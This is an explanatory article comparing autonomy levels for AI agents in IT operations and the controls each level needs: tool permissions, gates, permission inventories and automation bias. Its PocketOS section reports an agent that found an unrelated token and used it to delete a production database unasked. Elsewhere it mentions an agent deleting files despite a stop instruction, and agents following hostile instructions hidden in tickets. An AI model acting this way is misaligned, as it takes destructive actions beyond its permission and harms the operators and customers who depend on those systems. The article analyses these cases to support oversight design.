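# Autonomy levels for AI agents in IT operations: copilot, analyst, planner-executor and closed-loop controller compared by risk

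## What operations agents do and how the four levels are defined

An operations agent is a system built on a large language model that works on incidents or changes in running IT systems by calling tools over several steps. Most of the tools are ones engineers already use: log search, dashboards, ticketing systems, repositories of configuration files, and the interfaces for restarting services or changing network routes. Two neighbouring fields use such agents. Network operations (NetOps) configures and repairs communication networks, and AIOps (artificial intelligence for IT operations) applies AI to finding and fixing faults in software services and the machines they run on.

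Organisations grant these agents very different amounts of authority. One agent may only look up records for an engineer, while another can restart failing servers overnight without approval. An agent's level depends on the most powerful action it can take without a new human decision. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 sources published in *Computer Science Review*, distinguishes four levels. A copilot finds and summarises information. An analyst chooses its own diagnostic queries and reports a probable cause. A planner-executor drafts changes and carries them out after approval. A closed-loop controller acts within fixed limits without a human decision each time.

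### The work of an incident

Suppose an online shop's checkout service must answer 99.9% of requests within 300 milliseconds. Engineers call this kind of target a service-level objective. At 14:00 a team deploys a new release of the payment service, which checkout calls for every order. By 14:15 checkout is slow and customers are abandoning their baskets.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes how a payment release can disrupt checkout. The new code keeps objects in a cache, a store of recently used data, that has no size limit. Memory fills up, and the program repeatedly pauses to clear it. Payment calls slow down, checkout resends them, and the extra traffic slows everything further. The paper uses this case to separate terms that people tend to confuse under pressure. The alert is a symptom, the abandoned orders are the impact,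 and the release's configuration is a root cause, meaning the earliest point in the chain of causes traced so far where an operator could have stepped in. The root cause may not be in the component with the most alarming readings. In this case checkout looks worst, but the problem began in the payment release.

The on-call engineer, who answers alerts during a shift, has five kinds of work, which often overlap or repeat: detection, triage, diagnosis, mitigation and learning. Detection is largely automatic. Monitoring software watches the telemetry (the logs, metrics and request traces that a running system produces) and raises an alert when the readings look abnormal or threaten the objective. In triage, the engineer groups related alerts, judges how serious they are and finds the team that owns the problem. Triage takes judgment, since checkout and payment may both raise alerts and the first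 one may well reach the wrong team.

Diagnosis centres on root cause analysis, working out which fault or change produced the symptoms. Zhao and colleagues divide this stage into localisation, which ranks the places to look, and diagnosis proper, which explains what went wrong there. Mitigation then ends the effect on users but does not always remove the cause. Restarting the payment service, for example, clears its memory and helps for a while. A rollback, which returns a system to its state before a change, takes the faulty release out of service. Even then, recovery is complete only when checkout meets its objective again and the queues behind it have cleared. Time to mitigate is measured from the start of an incident until its effect on users ends. In the last stage, the team uses what it has learned to add a test, improve a monitor, or correct the runbook, the written instructions for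 handling a known kind of incident.

Diagnosis is hard because telemetry gives a partial view. Logs contain detailed local information, but every component writes them differently. Metrics take few resources to collect, but very different failures can produce similar numbers. Request traces follow a request from service to service and show where the time went, but most systems keep only a sample of them and some services produce none. Zhao and colleagues point out that reasoning cannot replace missing observations. When the evidence is insufficient, an agent has to ask for another measurement or report that it cannot distinguish between the remaining explanations.

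Much of the remaining context is prose, such as tickets, manuals, notes attached to code changes and handover messages between shifts. Bilal and colleagues see the main use for language models in the work between stages, where engineers spend their time turning a ticket into a telemetry query, the query results into hypotheses, a hypothesis into a mitigation, and the mitigation into a change record. Older AIOps software mostly ran the same steps for every incident, whereas an agent chooses its next step based on the last result. Zhao and colleagues call a system agentic when it has at least two of four properties: an explicit operational goal, a memory of the investigation so far, repeated selection of observations or tools, and a decision to stop, escalate or act that depends on new evidence.

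### One incident at four levels

The same slow checkout calls for quite different behaviour from an agent at each level.

| Level | What the agent does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Finds the record of the 14:00 deployment, the latency graphs and the relevant runbook page; summarises them with links; suggests a query to run next | Run the query, work out the cause, choose and apply a fix |
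| Analyst | Runs its own queries over logs, metrics and request traces; tests rival explanations; reports the payment release as the likeliest cause, with its evidence | Judge the report, choose and apply a fix |
| Planner-executor | Drafts a rollback of the payment release, with the checks it must pass and a plan for applying it in stages; applies it once an engineer approves | Approve, amend or refuse the plan |
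| Closed-loop controller | Detects the slowdown, rolls the release back because its owners have permitted that action in advance, and watches whether checkout recovers | Set the limits beforehand; review exceptions and the record afterwards |

The table ranks agents by authority, not ability. Zhao and colleagues note that a controller may be able to perform one pre-approved recovery action without any general skill at diagnosis, while a system capable of sophisticated diagnosis may have only read permission. A copilot therefore remains a copilot if it learns to choose better queries or gets a stronger model. Giving it a credential that lets it restart the payment service without approval raises its level, even if its model is weak.

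### Where the ladder comes from

The separation of ability from authority is older than language models and comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. An early and much-cited scale by Sheridan and Verplank ranked all automation on ten levels, with more automation always meaning less human control. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divided work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. A designer could then choose how far to automate each stage. An analyst agent, for example, automates the first two stages extensively and the last not at all. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. This applies to agents that only give advice, since the people who receive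 the advice work differently because of it.

The idea of applying a ladder of autonomy levels to IT operations took shape at IBM as autonomic computing, named after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat without conscious attention. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) proposed computing systems that manage themselves according to an administrator's goals. In the basic design, each component has a manager program that monitors it, analyses the readings, plans a response and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge at every step.

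One of their examples closely resembles the shop's incident. An accounting system installs an upgrade made up of five new modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system immediately goes back to the old version. A diagnostic program then analyzes the log files and the dependencies between modules, infers which of the three caused the problem, and sends a ticket to a developer. The system restores service before looking for the cause, as a good on-call engineer often does.

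Kephart and Chess expected automated functions to begin by only collecting information for administrators, later suggest courses of action, and eventually make and act on lower-level decisions themselves. In *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, published the same year, Ganek and Corbi described a similar progression in five levels for a whole IT department. At the third level, "predictive", the system recommends actions and staff approve and start them. At the fourth, "adaptive", the system takes the action itself. One reason they wanted IT departments to move up the levels was that operator error accounted for about 40% of system outages in the data they cited. They attributed these errors to the complexity of the systems and the pressure to decide within seconds, rather than to poor training.

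Both IBM papers link greater autonomy to trust. Kephart and Chess wrote that people would hand over decisions as the technology improved and they trusted it more. Ganek and Corbi expected systems to move from advice to action once people had become comfortable with the advice. Comfort is a weak basis for that step, because an engineer can come to rely on an agent's sound advice about easy incidents without knowing how it behaves when a change goes wrong halfway through. Bilal and colleagues place operations agents in the autonomic tradition, but add that language models bring their own failures, including manipulation through the text an agent reads. Their ladder begins with the tools and pairs each higher level with stronger controls around the agent.

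### Read, propose and execute tools

Bilal and colleagues sort an agent's tools into three groups. Read tools fetch evidence, for example by searching logs, querying request traces or looking up the deployment history. Propose tools draft a change, such as the exact edit that would restore the old payment release. Execute tools apply a change to a live system.

The groups matter because all tool calls look alike from the model's side. The model produces a short piece of structured text, and other software acts on it. A query for checkout's response times and a command that deletes checkout's servers may differ by a few words. *Why LLM-based Agents Matter for Network Operations and AIOps*, a post by the survey's lead author (mbilal84), argues that permission to inspect metrics, tickets and network layout should never include permission to alter routing, change firewall rules or restart services.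 Keeping propose tools apart from execute tools also lets a person or a program check a draft before anything happens.

The survey is slightly unclear about which tools count as propose tools. Bilal and colleagues include reports and hypotheses among the outputs of propose tools, yet their table of levels gives the analyst, whose whole output is a report on hypotheses, only read and diagnosis tools. Defining a propose tool more narrowly, as one that drafts a change, avoids this problem and suits questions of risk better. Under this definition, copilots and analysts have read tools, including tools for diagnosis, while planner-executors have read, propose and execute tools. A closed-loop controller differs in that it can use execute tools without waiting for anyone, as long as it stays within an action envelope, which is a fixed set of permitted actions, targets and rates.

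### The assurance contract

A list of tools does not say what an agent must do before it uses one. Bilal and colleagues therefore describe each level by an assurance contract with five parts, which they write as

C_k = (T_k, R_k, G_k, U_k, B_k)

The letter k stands for the level. The five headings stay the same from copilot to closed-loop controller, and what goes under them changes.

- T_k is the set of permitted tools, sorted into read, propose and execute.
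- R_k is the required evidence, which the agent must collect before it reaches a conclusion or acts. For a rollback of the payment release this might include the deployment record, request traces that place the delay inside the payment service, and confirmation that the old release still works with the current database.
- G_k is the set of gates. A gate is a check outside the model that can refuse an action and that the agent cannot skip. Some gates wait for a person's approval. Others test an invariant, a property that must stay true during and after a change, such as "the payment database is unreachable from the internet".
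- U_k covers rollout and audit duties: how a change goes out, how to undo it and what record it leaves. A typical rollout duty is a canary, a first, small application of the change, which engineers or monitoring software watch before anyone widens it.
- B_k is the set of budgets. They cap the number of tool calls, the amount of text the model processes, the time it takes and the risk it may run. An agent that exhausts a budget has to stop and hand over to a person.

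Gates and canaries both limit the blast radius, the number of users, services or machines that an action can harm. A canary that sends 2% of payment traffic to the restored release exposes far fewer customers to a mistake than switching all traffic at once would.

Reviewers can check whether an agent kept its contract by using the evidence trace, the ordered record of every tool call the agent made and what each call returned. Formally, an agent has kept its contract when the trace contains all the required evidence, the agent stayed within its budgets, every executed action passed the approval gate, and rollout, rollback and audit followed the agreed procedure. All four conditions must hold, so a good outcome doesn't excuse a missing step. For example, an agent that rolls back the right release but bypasses the approval gate has broken its contract, and reviewers should treat the case as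 a failure even if checkout recovers within two minutes.

Bilal and colleagues distinguish the contract from several commonly used documents that resemble it. A safety case argues that a system is acceptably safe. An access-control profile determines which operations a system permits. A model card reports a model's characteristics and limitations. The contract permits an agent to use a particular tool at a particular autonomy level only with specified evidence, after a specified check, and with a specified way to reverse the action.

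A gate protects only against what its designers modelled. If it tests whether the payment database is reachable from the internet, it will pass a change that keeps the database private but breaks its connection to checkout, unless somebody wrote a rule for that too. A gate can also use stale data or contain errors. The risk budget is a ceiling on the probability that an action violates a policy or an invariant. It is even harder to pin down, because somebody has to estimate that probability over a stated range of incidents, with an independent way of recognising violations. Bilal and colleagues say that the model cannot simply supply the number. They offer the contract as a template for design and reporting, and do not claim that anyone has implemented or validated every part of it at every level.

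### How the main damage changes with the level

The four levels are based on the claim that the main harms change as agents gain autonomy. According to Bilal and colleagues, the main harms at the low levels are wasted time, unsupported advice and misleading explanations, while at the high levels they are unsafe changes, late rollbacks and actions that are hard to audit.

In the shop, a copilot might link to a runbook page that describes last year's payment service, and the engineer loses twenty minutes. An analyst might write a fluent but mistaken account that blames the database, and a second team is woken unnecessarily. Checkout stays slow for longer in both cases, but neither agent has made the system itself worse. A planner-executor can make it worse, for example by restoring an old payment release that cannot read the records the new one has written, so that slow payments become failed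 payments. A closed-loop controller might do the same without anyone watching, mistake the resulting errors for a new incident, and act again. If its record of those actions is incomplete, the engineers who arrive later must find out what the agent did before they can undo it.

At the low levels, a person can catch the agent's mistakes before they affect the live system. At the high levels, the person has either approved a plan in advance or is absent, so the gates have to catch those mistakes instead. Some errors, such as fluent but false model output, occur at every level. Others become more serious once an agent can propose or execute changes: choosing the wrong tool or target, following hostile instructions hidden in a ticket, acting on a system that has changed since the agent checked it, or failing to roll back a change.

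Bilal and colleagues call this a qualitative design rule, not an empirical measurement. They derive it from what each level's tools can do and how strong its gates are. They did not count incidents, so the rule does not quantify how much more dangerous a planner-executor is than an analyst. It concerns how severe failures are, not how often they occur. Strong gates make a mistake less likely to reach the live system, so two planner-executors with the same tools but different gates can carry very different risks.

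The line between low and high levels is also less sharp than the rule suggests, because bad advice can lead to a bad change. If the analyst's account persuades the engineer to restart the database during the evening rush, customers suffer just as they would if the agent had restarted it. The lead author, writing as mbilal84, accepts part of this. He writes that an agent which recommends causes and procedures can affect the operator's judgement, and that the risk is then no longer merely theoretical. Protection at the low levels therefore depends on the attention of the person on call, who may be tired, new to the service, or inclined to believe a well-written report. There is little experience to test the rule against at the high levels, since most of the systems that researchers have evaluated so far only advise or read.

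## Finding out which level a system is really at

An agent's level depends on what it can reach, which the people who run it may not fully know. They remember the tools they connected but may forget an old access token in a configuration file or a rule that automatically merges routine changes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "action space" for everything an agent can reach: its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. A permission inventory lists what is in that space, and the most powerful entry determines the agent's level.

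### Taking a permission inventory

1. List every tool and credential the agent can reach. A credential is anything that proves an identity to another system, such as a password, a key or an access token. Include whatever the agent's user account can open on the machine where it runs.
2. Mark each entry as read, propose or execute.
3. Follow the indirect routes, where one entry leads to another or where a proposal takes effect without anyone looking at it.
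4. Name the strongest act the agent can complete without a new human decision.

The marks in step 2 should reflect what the receiving system will accept, however the team uses the tool. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a service mesh, a layer of software that carries traffic between services. The interfaces that show its routes and retries can also change how much traffic each service receives. A team that only looks at the routes may list the mesh as a read tool, but it belongs under execute unless the agent's credential blocks calls that make changes. They also treat test tools, which run health checks or replay recorded traffic, as a separate category. Replaying traffic against the live payment service puts load on it, so the replay tool also counts as execute.

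Step 3 takes the most work, because a tool that looks like a propose tool can let an agent act alone. Suppose the shop's agent can only open change requests in the repository that holds the payment service's configuration. If the repository merges every request that passes its automatic tests, and a deployment program applies whatever the repository contains, the agent can change the live service without a person's approval. The tests are still a gate, since they can refuse the change. A token in a file the agent can read has a similar effect, because an agent with permission only to read can use the token to act.

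In step 4, a new human decision means that a person considers a particular action after the agent has chosen it. Starting the agent in the morning doesn't count, nor does a setting that approves all later commands in advance. Zhao and colleagues use A_t^allowed for the set of actions an agent can take at time t without such a decision. They add that further evidence can make the agent surer of its diagnosis but cannot enlarge the set. An inventory establishes which actions the set contains, including any that its owners never meant to allow.

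Past behaviour is a poor substitute for this inventory, because an agent in a company may have a powerful credential within reach for months before using it. Zhao and colleagues classify research systems by the authority each one exercised when its developers evaluated it, which is sensible for judging published evidence. The inventory also goes out of date whenever someone adds a tool, stores a new token or changes a merge rule.

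### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live production database, which those firms depended on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It had access to infrastructure, but nobody had asked it to handle an incident or change a live system. The case matters for operations agents because they often have a command line and a credential, as this agent did.

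Most of the detail comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it encountered a credential that did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage area at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single request to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to give Railway instructions. Railway's system did not require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

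The volume's backups appeared to have been deleted with it. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

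The permanent loss was much smaller than the first reports suggested. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) in Tom's Hardware, which had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by then. Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disaster and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He also conceded a design fault, which was that customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in the dashboard, while the same deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway has since given the API the same 48 hours.

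Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether the token's access could have been narrower. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each was effectively a master key. Abdelwahab replied that this token had the widest scope available and that narrower ones existed, including some tied to a single project and environment. He accepted that Railway's steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. His list of token types supports part of Crane's complaint, because apart from a scheme meant for third-party applications, the types differ in which projects they cover, not in which operations they permit. A token for PocketOS's production project alone might well have allowed the same deletion.

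Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("it's entirely this guy's fault"), reported that online opinion had turned against Crane, and Alvim (2026), in *Bad Vibes*, accused him of shifting responsibility for his own decisions onto software. When critics said he had given the agent too much access, Crane replied that he "didn't give it access, it found it", according to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing. His reply may matter for blame, but it doesn't change the system's level, because an action space includes whatever the agent can find. The critics have a point about the long-lived token in a readable file, as does Crane about the provider's API, which destroyed production data on a single unconfirmed request.

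Alvim also objected to the word "confessed". When Crane asked for an explanation, the model listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The model generated this explanation after the event, and the explanation may not describe what led to the request. The token, the request and Railway's response are firmer evidence.

An inventory of the agent's reach on the morning of 24 April might have looked like this:

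| Within the agent's reach | Ordinary purpose | What it permitted | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project files | Material for the staging task | Reading, including the file that held the token | Read |
| Command line | Running and testing code | Sending requests to outside services | Execute, given a credential |
| Railway token | Adding and removing web domains | Operations across the whole account, including deleting production volumes | Execute |

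Step 3 would have caught the problem, provided whoever carried it out searched the readable files for credentials and then checked what each one permitted. Checking permissions is essential because Crane, who had made the token, thought of it as a token for managing domains. If he had listed it as "domains", the inventory would have missed the danger. A harmless test, such as using the token to list the storage volumes of an unrelated project, would have shown that its scope was far too wide.

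Applying step 4 shows that the strongest action this agent could take without a new human decision was to delete the production database. It had the authority of a closed-loop controller without the action envelope meant to confine one.

### Capability, permission and reach

Crane stressed that PocketOS had used the best model on the market and given it explicit safety rules, but neither fact determined the agent's level. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, rates each agent twice, once for what it can do and once for what the organisation allows it to do.

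The capability scale runs from C1, a model that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, a system that can run a whole operation. The scale of allowed autonomy runs from A1 to A5 and describes what people still do. At A1 they do the work themselves and use the agent for single tasks. At A2 the agent advises, and at A3 it carries out several steps under supervision. At A4 people set goals and limits but no longer approve individual actions, and at A5 they set only policy.

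Reviewers assess capability first because it limits which levels are worth considering. A C3 agent can receive A3 at most. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable, and choose a lower level if it is not. An application that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign. Zheng and colleagues applied the process to a highly capable data engineering agent and deliberately gave it a lower allowed level. They compare this to an employee who is able to do a job but still needs a manager's approval. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) makes the same distinction between a system's authority and the capability of its model.

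An agent's instructions can forbid what its credentials allow, as happened at PocketOS. The written instructions, as Crane describes them, prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested, but the agent's token still let it delete data. Crane concluded that such instructions are only advisory and that enforcement belongs in the API and the token system. He is right about that, whoever was to blame. An instruction influences what the model is likely to do but cannot block a request, so it is not a gate. Whoever takes the inventory should ignore the prompt and record what the agent's credentials and tools make possible.

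The ExxonMobil scale is also more lenient about reversible actions than the four levels are. Zheng and colleagues let an A3 agent act without approval if people can reverse the action or if some other safeguard limits the harm. By the definition used here, an agent that acts without a new human decision is a closed-loop controller even if every action is reversible. Reversibility is a good reason to grant an agent more authority, but it doesn't change how much the agent already has. For example, now that Railway has changed its API, an agent that sent the same deletion request would have just as much authority as before, but its owners would have two days to undo the damage.

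### Three ladders and their labels

Vendors and researchers number the levels differently. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes the scale used by Google's site reliability engineers, who keep the company's services running. It assigns each of five functions to either people or automation: monitoring, investigating, approving a change, applying it, and directing a multi-step response. The table compares Google's scale with those of the two surveys.

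| Level | Bilal and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Papapanagiotou and colleagues (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the four levels | No equivalent | L0: scores or ranks data that people supply | L0: people investigate, approve and act |
| Copilot | Read-only copilot | L1: retrieves, summarises and recommends | L1: investigates and suggests; people approve and act |
| Analyst | Tool-grounded analyst | L2: chooses its own read-only queries | L1, as above |
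| Planner-executor | Write-limited planner-executor | L3: prepares or carries out an approved, bounded action | L2: applies a change once a person approves |
| Closed-loop controller | Closed loop in a narrow action envelope | L4: carries out pre-approved, reversible actions | L3: acts alone in well-defined scenarios; L4: plans and adapts a whole response |

Google's L1 covers both copilots and analysts because it is defined by who investigates, regardless of whether the agent chose its own queries. The levels above it therefore don't match the same numbers on Zhao and colleagues' ladder. An L2 agent only reads data on Zhao and colleagues' ladder, but on Google's it changes live systems after approval. The mismatch is worse at L3, which means supervised action on Zhao and colleagues' ladder and unsupervised action on Google's. A contract or risk assessment that gives a level without naming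 the ladder could therefore grant an agent far more authority than the signatories intended.

Google's top level, L4, also allows more autonomy than the top levels of the other two ladders. A Google L4 system devises its own sequence of actions for incidents that no simple playbook covers, and tries something else if the first attempt fails. Zhao and colleagues restrict their L4 to actions that people have approved in advance, and Bilal and colleagues want a narrow action envelope. Google's L3 is the closer match for a closed-loop controller. A Google L4 system fits the definition only if its plans stay inside an action envelope.

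Agents that draft changes but cannot apply them are hard to classify. Zhao and colleagues' definition of L3 includes preparing an approved action, yet their review puts a system that writes automation scripts at L1. This ambiguity hardly matters for a permission inventory, because the reviewer lists the propose tool and checks where its drafts end up.

The two surveys also reach different totals. Bilal and colleagues classify 13 evaluated systems as one copilot, seven analysts and five planner-executors, and find no broad, independently assured closed loop. Zhao and colleagues review 22 systems and find 14 copilots, six read-only investigators, no supervised operators and two bounded closed loops. The surveys use different selections of systems and different requirements for the top level. Zhao and colleagues include any agent that acts alone within narrow limits, even if nobody has independently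 checked its safeguards.

Nissist, one of their two closed loops, retrieves steps from troubleshooting guides to help engineers end incidents. Its developers called it a copilot, but Zhao and colleagues put it at L4 because it automatically executes the actions its tooling supports and leaves only the others to the on-call engineer. If an engineer's request for help leads to an action that nobody then approves, the agent has acted alone, even though the engineer is present throughout. The L4 rating could still be argued against, because Zhao and colleagues themselves describe the execution as semi-automated in one passage. A buyer who read only the word "copilot" would expect a system that cannot take actions itself.

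Google's paper has a similar case, a command-line assistant listed among its L1 tools. People are supposed to apply every change at L1, but this assistant can also start certain mitigations, such as draining traffic from a location, after an automatic safety check. That makes it at least a planner-executor, and whether it ranks higher depends on whether the engineer confirms each drain. One product can also operate at two levels. Google's acting agent, for example, waits for approval on critical operations but handles minor incidents alone.

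### Placing two commercial products

A vendor's documentation gives a provisional level, which the customer's settings can raise. Railway's assistant, Railway Agent, manages services, diagnoses failed deployments and opens pull requests. According to Abdelwahab, it stages every destructive operation for the user to review before anything takes effect. The agent is therefore a planner-executor by default for deletions. He doesn't say that all other changes wait for review. If the agent can restart a service without review, it is a closed-loop controller for restarts. Its pull requests need the same check as the shop's change requests, since some customers' repositories will merge them automatically.

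Cursor is harder to place because its level depends on the mode. According to Crane's description of the vendor's material, Plan Mode limits the agent to read-only operations until the user approves, which would again make it a planner-executor. He also reports that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its limits, after an agent had deleted files despite an instruction to stop. At PocketOS, no approval step stood between the agent and Railway, so Cursor had a controller's authority in practice. A reviewer needs to know which mode is on, who can change it, and what happens if it fails.

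Railway also lets outside agents, including Cursor, connect through a dedicated server. The customer chooses which workspaces and projects an agent may use, and the server issues short-lived tokens that are never stored on disk. This closes the route the PocketOS agent took. Abdelwahab says the server's predefined set of tools also makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because a fixed set of tools protects a database only if none of them can delete it, or if something outside the model checks each deletion.

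### Duties at every level

Some duties apply even to a copilot, because people may discover that they misjudged its level only after it has acted. The first is to give each agent its own identity. When an agent asked Railway's API to delete PocketOS's volume, the API could not distinguish the request from one sent by an engineer or a deployment script. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require every agent to have an identity that machines can distinguish from a person's. Systems can then refuse an agent the actions reserved for people, and investigators can attribute each action to the agent that took it. Without such an identity, the evidence trace may show what the agent called while the provider's records attribute the call to an engineer who did not make it.

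An agent also should not use the standing credentials of the people who built or run it. Engineers accumulate access over the years, and they use it with knowledge the agent lacks, such as which database the business depends on. Google's rule is to grant agents access on demand, with only the permissions the task needs. In the shop, an analyst investigating slow payments could receive a credential that reads the payment service's request traces and expires after an hour. If it then found an engineer's token in a file, it could still use that token to gain more access, so the files an agent can read must not contain such tokens.

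Least privilege, the practice of granting only the access a task requires, applies to tools as well as credentials. Bilal and colleagues advise against giving agents a general command line by default, and prefer narrow tools with defined inputs and limited scope. Narrow tools are less convenient, because someone has to build one for each kind of query and the agent will sometimes have to stop and ask for one it doesn't have. A general command line avoids that work, but it makes the inventory of what the agent can do almost impossible to complete, because the inventory must then include every program on the machine and every service those programs can contact.

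## Copilot: read-only support for the person on call

At the lowest level, Bilal and colleagues let an agent search, retrieve records, summarise them and suggest queries. Zhao and colleagues leave the choice of evidence and every action to the person on call.

*How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (Nakamura and Eguchi, 2026) describes a chatbot close to this level that helped run the network at Interop Tokyo, a Japanese trade exhibition, in 2025. 105 engineers used it over two weeks. It searched design documents, read tickets and sent commands to routers and switches. The software that relayed those commands could also change device settings, so the researchers disabled that function. The chatbot chose some of its own commands, so it was partly an analyst.

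### The slow checkout with a copilot

At 14:15 the shop's on-call engineer receives the alert with the copilot's short summary and links. The summary includes a suggested query comparing payment response times before and after the 14:00 release. The engineer runs it and sees that payment calls slowed down soon after the release. She asks whether the previous release is still available, and the copilot finds it. She then decides to roll back and enters the command herself.

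Google's read-only system, AI Alert, prepares this kind of summary. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, it intercepts an alert before a person sees it and spends about two minutes searching monitoring data, logs, recent changes and similar past incidents. The search has a tight time limit because any delay postpones the repair. AI Alert adds its findings to the original alert, so the engineer can still see what the monitoring software reported.

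### What goes wrong in a summary

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on 50 closed security incidents at Google. The model summarized each incident from its ticket, with the final summary removed. Fifteen security analysts then compared the model's version with the one a colleague had written at the time. In 211 comparisons, they found that the model had left out important details in 35% and introduced factual errors in 42%. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is now old, and current models may do much better. But the task was also easier than a live incident, because the ticket already contained everything the summary needed.

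**Missing or wrong citations.** A copilot may make a claim without linking to a record, or link to a record that does not support the claim. For example, it may report that the payment service's memory use is normal but link to yesterday's graph. Software can easily detect a missing link, but a person has to open a wrong link to notice the mistake.

*ARGUS* (Senja, Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes a read-only assistant for Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many machines. The assistant is instructed to cite each piece of evidence by number, list any signals it could not retrieve, and write "Unknown" where evidence is missing. Because it might not follow these instructions, ARGUS also has a program that rejects a report if the assistant has not collected a minimum set of evidence for that type of alert. The program checks that the evidence is there, which is easier than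 checking that the assistant has read it correctly.

Suppose the copilot finds a runbook from last year that recommends letting checkout retry failed payment calls more often. That once helped with brief network faults, but now it would add traffic to a payment service that is already struggling. To spot outdated instructions, Zhao and colleagues suggest checking whether their version matches the running system and when someone last confirmed them. At Interop Tokyo, the chatbot's document store included configuration files for 166 devices from the previous year's network. Such files are useful as examples, but they can lead to wrong answers about the current network.

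**The summary may leave out a decisive signal**, which is harder to notice because nothing in it looks wrong. The copilot may have retrieved so much material that it overlooked the record that mattered. Zhao and colleagues list repeated broad queries, growing amounts of text and unstable answers as signs of this. The copilot may also have had no access to the record. ARGUS, for example, could not inspect accounts it had no credentials for, which caused two failures in its evaluation. A list of the sources searched, including those that returned nothing or denied access, helps the engineer spot gaps. If the deployment history is not on the list, she knows to check it herself.

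**Secrets or personal data in the summary.** Payment logs may contain customers' email addresses or an access token. If the copilot copies them into the incident channel, many more people can read them than can open the logs. Kramer and colleagues considered their incident records so sensitive that they turned off logging for the experiment and ruled out models from other companies. Signs of a leak are text formatted like a key or card number, or details that some readers don't have permission to see at the source. A copied token is also dangerous because any agent that reads the channel can find it, as the PocketOS agent found one in a file.

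### Automation bias

All four failures do more harm when the reader does not check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Over-reliance was also a central concern in interviews with 25 security practitioners for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026).

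The bias causes two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and omission. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as a suggestion to restart a healthy database. An error of omission is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it.

Bono (2025) tested both in a randomised trial at Microsoft, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. The trial used a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees report as suspicious. Bono assigned 167 professional security analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails. One group worked without the agent, another saw its verdicts and reasons, and the third received the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an agent was involved. Each set included one malicious email that the agent had supposedly cleared, with a plausible reason, and one harmless email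 it had supposedly flagged.

Analysts who saw the agent's false all-clear missed the malicious email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those working without the agent. When the agent raised a false alarm, analysts wrongly judged the harmless email malicious 54% of the time, compared with 48% without the agent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The analysts had good reason to trust the agent. Bono had told them that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, and its help raised the share of harmless emails they cleared correctly from 65% to 86%. With 19 harmless emails in each set, that meant about four fewer false alarms per analyst, but 0.29 more missed attacks. On those figures, trusting the agent is worthwhile unless a missed attack is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm. In operations, missing a problem is often that much worse. If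 a copilot wrongly reports that the payment release is healthy, the outage may last an hour longer, whereas an unnecessary look at the release takes a few minutes.

Bono argued instead that showing analysts the emails the agent has judged safe achieves little, since they mostly agree with it. The product closes those reports itself. His results partly support this, because the arrangement did not significantly reduce the share of attacks found, even when the agent was wrong fairly often. But it gives the agent authority to close reports alone, so nobody sees the attacks it misses.

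Time pressure may make the errors caused by wrong AI advice more serious. In an experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathologists' estimates of the share of tumour cells in a sample before and after AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, a pathologist dropped a correct judgement because of wrong advice. In another 29, correct advice fixed a mistake. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but appeared to make the resulting errors larger. These are descriptive figures from medicine, so they are only weak evidence about on-call work.

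Long explanations are a poor remedy for over-reliance. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase it, but that they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the exact ten minutes of a graph is therefore more useful than three paragraphs of reasoning. Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance. In the shop, the engineer could take a few seconds to write down her own first guess before opening the copilot's summary. Her team can also watch for very short reviews and little inspection of the evidence, which Zhao and colleagues associate with automation bias.

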